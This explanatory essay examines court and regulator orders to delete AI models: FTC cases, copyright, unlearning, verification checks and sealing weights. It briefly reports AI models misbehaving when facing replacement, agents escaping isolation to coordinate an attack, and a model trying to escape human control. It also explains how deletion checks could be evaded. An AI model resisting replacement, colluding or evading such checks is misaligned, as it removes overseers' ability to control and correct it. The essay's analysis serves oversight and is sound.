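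The next order went further, requiring WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to delete any model trained on improperly collected data and swear that they had done so. The companies had collected the data from children through a weight-loss app without properly asking their parents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not accused the companies of training a model on the data, and nobody had identified a model that the order would cover.

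Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff followed, searched and accused innocent customers after false matches. The FTC required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. This was the first of the four orders to deal directly with copies held by others, but deleting those copies depended on the third parties' cooperation.

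| Order | Models covered | Deadline | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Anything derived from the app's data | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models built with users' biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models built with children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Algorithms developed from the collected images | 45 days for the images; 60 days to instruct third parties | Written confirmation |

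The Rite Aid deadlines come from The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance*. The account of the written confirmation comes from Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement*.

Deletion appealed to the FTC partly because the agency had few ways to make these companies pay. It often can't fine a company for a first offence, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main method of recovering money for past violations. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that some commissioners may have promoted deletion as a replacement. Deletion probably survived the 2021 ruling because it prevents future use of the model and involves no payment.

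### Orders in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether App Store customers had enough money to pay. The Korean service Kakao Pay had supplied data on about 40 million users without their consent. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and Apple, but the destruction order was Alipay's only penalty. The announcement included no deadline and no method of checking that the model had been destroyed. According to a commentary published by IAPP, European privacy regulators have so far concentrated on deleting data instead. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own sanctions, as Edaily reported, but the case did not concern the order against Alipay.

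The FTC has moved away from the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of the "more extreme measures" but did not rule it out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

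According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OKCupid data, and nine days later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models. It did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The deletion came twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, and outsiders had no list of models to check it against.

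### Copyright and the power to destroy a model

A much older power in American copyright law allows a court that finds infringement to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of illegal copies and of the equipment for making them, such as printing plates. A model that has memorised a book and can reproduce it might count as a copy, as equipment, or both.

No court seems to have used this power to order the destruction of a large AI model. The New York Times asked for such an order in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In the best-known settlement so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated book files, but it did not have to delete a model.

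European judges have disagreed about whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures used in training. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are closer to the Munich court, arguing that weights are stable files from which a skilled attacker can recover protected work, so a filter that hides the work from ordinary users makes no legal difference.

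Even if American courts agreed, copyright would be an unreliable way to remove a dangerous model. The copyright owner would have to ask the court to order its destruction, and most owners would presumably rather have money.

### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. If any of the training data was unlawful, the developer must delete the whole model, however little that data contributed. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundred million documents and ten of them came from a hacked email account. Leaving them out would have made almost no difference to the model, but the FTC's usual wording would still require the developer to delete it. He thinks the orders so far were reasonable, but he worries that private lawyers will start asking for the same remedy, and that a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and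 force it into a large settlement.

FTC officials defended deletion by arguing that a company should not profit from breaking the law. A company that pays a $10 million fine but keeps a model worth $1 billion still profits from the violation. This reply is convincing for a company like Everalbum, whose software depended on its users' photos. It is much weaker for the ten emails, since deletion would take away far more than the company gained by using them.

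Wilf-Townsend would have judges ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work. The reviewer in Jotwell objects that the first question would be hard to answer, and that deletion is useful partly because nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy. Courts could make the first question easier by estimating the data's contribution roughly and relying more on the other questions.

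Christina Lee, a legal scholar discussed in the same review, distinguishes between harm from a model's data and harm from its use. If a company trained a model on stolen data, deletion takes away an improper gain. Deletion works more like a product recall when a lawfully built model hurts people, and nobody then has to prove that the company did anything wrong. Recalls range from a warning label or a minor repair to a halt in production with refunds. Lee also warns that deletion can hurt innocent businesses instead of the wrongdoer, because many companies may build products on one model.

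A dangerous frontier model belongs in her second category. The share of bad data matters little because the danger comes from what the finished model can do. A regulator should instead compare the model's risk with what users would lose if it were deleted. The FTC's broad wording, "in whole or in part", would still be useful because it can cover later models that the developer built from the dangerous one. But read literally, it would also cover a harmless spam filter trained on the model's answers.

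### Why unlearning is not a full substitute

Unlearning means removing part of what a model has learned while keeping the rest. A developer could remove knowledge of pathogens, for example, and keep selling the model for tasks like writing emails.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish two aims of unlearning: removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, and suppression, which stops the model from producing certain outputs. The most reliable way to remove data is to train a new model from the beginning without it, which is very expensive. Even then, the new model may infer the missing information from other sources. A developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses from the training set, but it can't find "how to make a toxic molecule" in the weights and erase it, because the model may have learned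 that from thousands of ordinary chemistry texts.

Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, and they often hide knowledge without removing it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that further training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading method had apparently removed from a model. This is a serious weakness if somebody steals the weights, but a customer who can only send questions to the developer's servers can't retrain the model this way.

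Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than removing it from a model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text after filtering out material useful for biological weapons. The models were resistant to relearning this material from up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information included in a user's question. The method also produces a new model, so the developer would still have to delete the old one.

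A court would have trouble checking whether unlearning had happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same weights can result from training with or without a particular piece of data. An inspector therefore can't tell from the weights alone what data was used, and has to examine the process that produced them.

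Whether unlearning is an adequate remedy depends on whether the concern is copyright or safety. Utsunomiya and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning can't cure unlawful training, just as returning stolen goods doesn't undo the theft. For a dangerous model, perfect unlearning would be enough, because the public needs protection from what the model can do, not from how the developer made it. But current methods are too easy to reverse for a regulator to rely on them alone. An order to unlearn would also have to cover the original weights, since a developer that kept a backup would still have the dangerous version.

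### How an inspector could check a deletion

To confirm a deletion, an inspector would have to rule out every place where a copy might be.

An honest inventory can still miss something, as happened with smallpox. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to two approved sites. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials from about the 1950s, two of which held live virus. Model weights are easier to lose track of than vials because engineers routinely copy them for testing, backup and further training.

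An inspector could combine several checks, since each finds different copies:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Every copy the developer has on record | Copies that nobody recorded or that staff left out |
| File fingerprints | Exact duplicates on any storage the inspector can search | Altered, compressed or encrypted copies |
| Access logs | Who opened or moved the file, and when | Copies from before the logs began; entries that an administrator erased |
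| Supervised erasure | Data left on particular drives | Drives the inspector never sees |
| Inspection of partners | Copies at cloud companies, contractors and outside testers | Partners the developer doesn't name or the court can't reach |
| Staff interviews, with rewards for reporting | Hidden copies that somebody knows about | Copies that everybody has forgotten |

#### Fingerprints and erasure

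A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Two identical files have the same code, so an inspector can search millions of files for a match without reading them. But changing a single weight changes the whole code, so a dishonest engineer could defeat the search in seconds by saving the weights in a different number format.

Flash drives are hard to erase properly because they often write new data to a fresh location and leave the old data in place. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) found that between 4% and 75% of the contents of single files survived attempts to erase them by overwriting. Erasing or shredding whole drives is safer, but the developer first has to move everything else off them, and could hide a 2-terabyte model among the data it moves.

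Computer scientists have developed a way to check erasure from outside, called a proof of secure erasure. Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed it for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The inspector sends the machine enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it has no room left for anything else. Filling a server with 10 terabytes of storage would take:

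80,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000,000 bits a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The inspector has to know the machine's true capacity, and a machine could be rigged to pass by storing the random data somewhere else. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with Relaxed Isolation Requirements* (Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, 2024) presents versions of the test that still work when the machine has outside help, partly by measuring how quickly it responds. Research on quantum cryptography offers proofs of deletion that don't depend on trusting the machine, but they only work for information stored in quantum states, not for ordinary weights, which anyone can copy before the test begins.

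Destroying encryption keys may be the most practical method. If a developer has always stored the weights in encrypted form and kept the keys in a few secure devices, destroying those devices makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. It does not affect copies saved in decrypted form. The method also works only if the developer set up its systems this way in advance, which a regulator could require in the same way as a living will.

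#### Descendants, distilled models and downloads

A complete search for the original file would still miss models built from it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes how other companies may fine-tune (further train) a developer's base model for their own purposes. Each fine-tuned version is a new file with a different fingerprint and may keep most of the original's abilities.

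Researchers can often recognise such descendants by comparing weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. An inspector could use a similar test on a suspicious model, but would need the weights of both that model and the deleted one. Descendants are harder to identify if nobody has kept a copy of the original.

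Distilled models are even harder to trace because they do not inherit the original's weights. One possible approach is for the developer to hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the original model's answers. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on such answers picks up traces of the watermark, which they could detect even when only 5% of the training text carried it. However, the developer has to add the watermark before the distillation, and a positive result shows only where the training text came from. An inspector would still have to test whether the new model was dangerous.

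Deletion is least effective for open-weight models. Microsoft released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and quickly withdrew it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that people had already downloaded and reshared the model under a licence that Microsoft could not revoke. They propose licences that let a developer withdraw permission later. Such licences could persuade law-abiding companies to stop using a dangerous model, but criminals would ignore them.

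These checks would be much better than a sworn statement alone, particularly if the inspector arrived before the developer knew about the order. They could make it risky for a large company to deliberately keep a copy, since dozens of employees might know about it. An engineer could still have a copy on a drive at home that the checks would miss.

### How much time deletion gains

Even a perfect deletion helps only until the original developer or another one trains a similar model.

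Retraining could take a few months. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, needed 30.84 million chip-hours of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about 78 days if all of them had run without a break. A developer repeating its own work would probably be faster, though it would still need time to adapt and test the new model. An order could forbid a replacement, but somebody would have to supervise the developer's training runs.

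The leading developers are very close in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI ability. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represented roughly four months of progress. But on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly drawn level.

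Open-weight models matter more for misuse because their users can remove the safeguards. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in October.

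These delays are counted from the closed model's release, so every month a regulator spends investigating reduces the benefit. The table shows each delay minus the time between release and completed deletion. It uses a gap of zero to four months between leading developers.

| Deletion complete | Until another leading developer catches up | Until open-weight models catch up in general ability | Until open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity |
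|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month after release | 0–3 months | 2 months | 5–6 months |
| 3 months after release | 0–1 month | None | 3–4 months |
| 6 months after release | None | None | 0–1 month |

A deletion order with Everalbum's ninety-day deadline, issued on the day a model came out, would therefore gain almost no time in general ability and three or four months in cybersecurity. Those months could still be valuable if software companies used them to fix the flaws such a model can find.

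The estimates are rough. The gaps are averages over many tests, and a model might be much further ahead in the one ability that makes it dangerous. Competitors may have caught up quickly because they could train on the leading models' answers, in which case deleting a model early would slow them down. The figures also cover only released models. Deleting an unreleased model that is well ahead of the public ones could gain more time, though a competitor might have an equally powerful unannounced model.

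How much deletion helps also depends on the type of danger. Deleting the weights prevents their theft, but a thief may find the replacement model just as useful. Deletion also stops a model that tried to escape human control, but a new model trained in the same way might develop the same tendency, so a developer that deletes the model without an investigation could repeat the mistake.

### Destroying the weights or sealing them

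The alternative to destroying a model is to lock away one copy and erase the rest. The FTC's orders already allow something like this for evidence, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the weights after an emergency shutdown. Such rules are rare and incomplete. Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments he surveyed fully specifies what must be preserved when somebody stops a system.

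The Hugging Face break-in shows why the records matter. OpenAI first described a single system straying from its test. Perez describes reports, published about five weeks later on 26 August 2026, that around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Investigators could not have discovered this if OpenAI had erased everything in July. Activity logs probably answer most questions about what happened, but researchers need the weights to find out whether a model would repeat the behavior under different conditions.

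A sealed copy also allows the developer to get the model back if a court later decides that the model was safe or the order was unlawful. Until then, the developer may have a weaker claim for compensation. Inspectors can also use the copy to look for models derived from it.

Some developers already keep their old models. Sam Altman wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI would store GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep old models available for research, and it also cited users' attachment to them, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026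 document that sets out how the model should behave, allows exceptions in extreme cases such as a legal requirement, so the promise should not prevent Anthropic from obeying a deletion order.

These promises were not designed for dangerous models. A developer that keeps its own weights can start using them again, and a thief can try to steal them. A sealed copy should therefore be stored outside the developer's control, on an encrypted drive with no connection to a network or to chips that could run the model. The court could use a method known since 1979 to divide the key among five institutions, so that any three together could decrypt the copy but any two would learn nothing about the key.

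Storing the model also has risks. Three key holders might be persuaded or forced to cooperate, and a government might find an urgent reason to use it. Temporary storage can also become permanent. The World Health Organization's member states have repeatedly postponed destroying the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus, partly because some scientists still want them for research.

For most models, sealing looks like the better first step. A developer that secretly kept a copy would defeat either order, so destroying the official copy adds little protection if the storage is good. Immediate destruction makes more sense if nobody can store the weights securely, or if the model is so far ahead of all others that a theft would be catastrophic. An order to seal could also require the holders to destroy the file after a set period, perhaps two years, unless a judge extends it. If open-weight models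 keep advancing as fast as they did in late 2026, they will have overtaken most sealed models long before then, and a thief would have little reason to want one.
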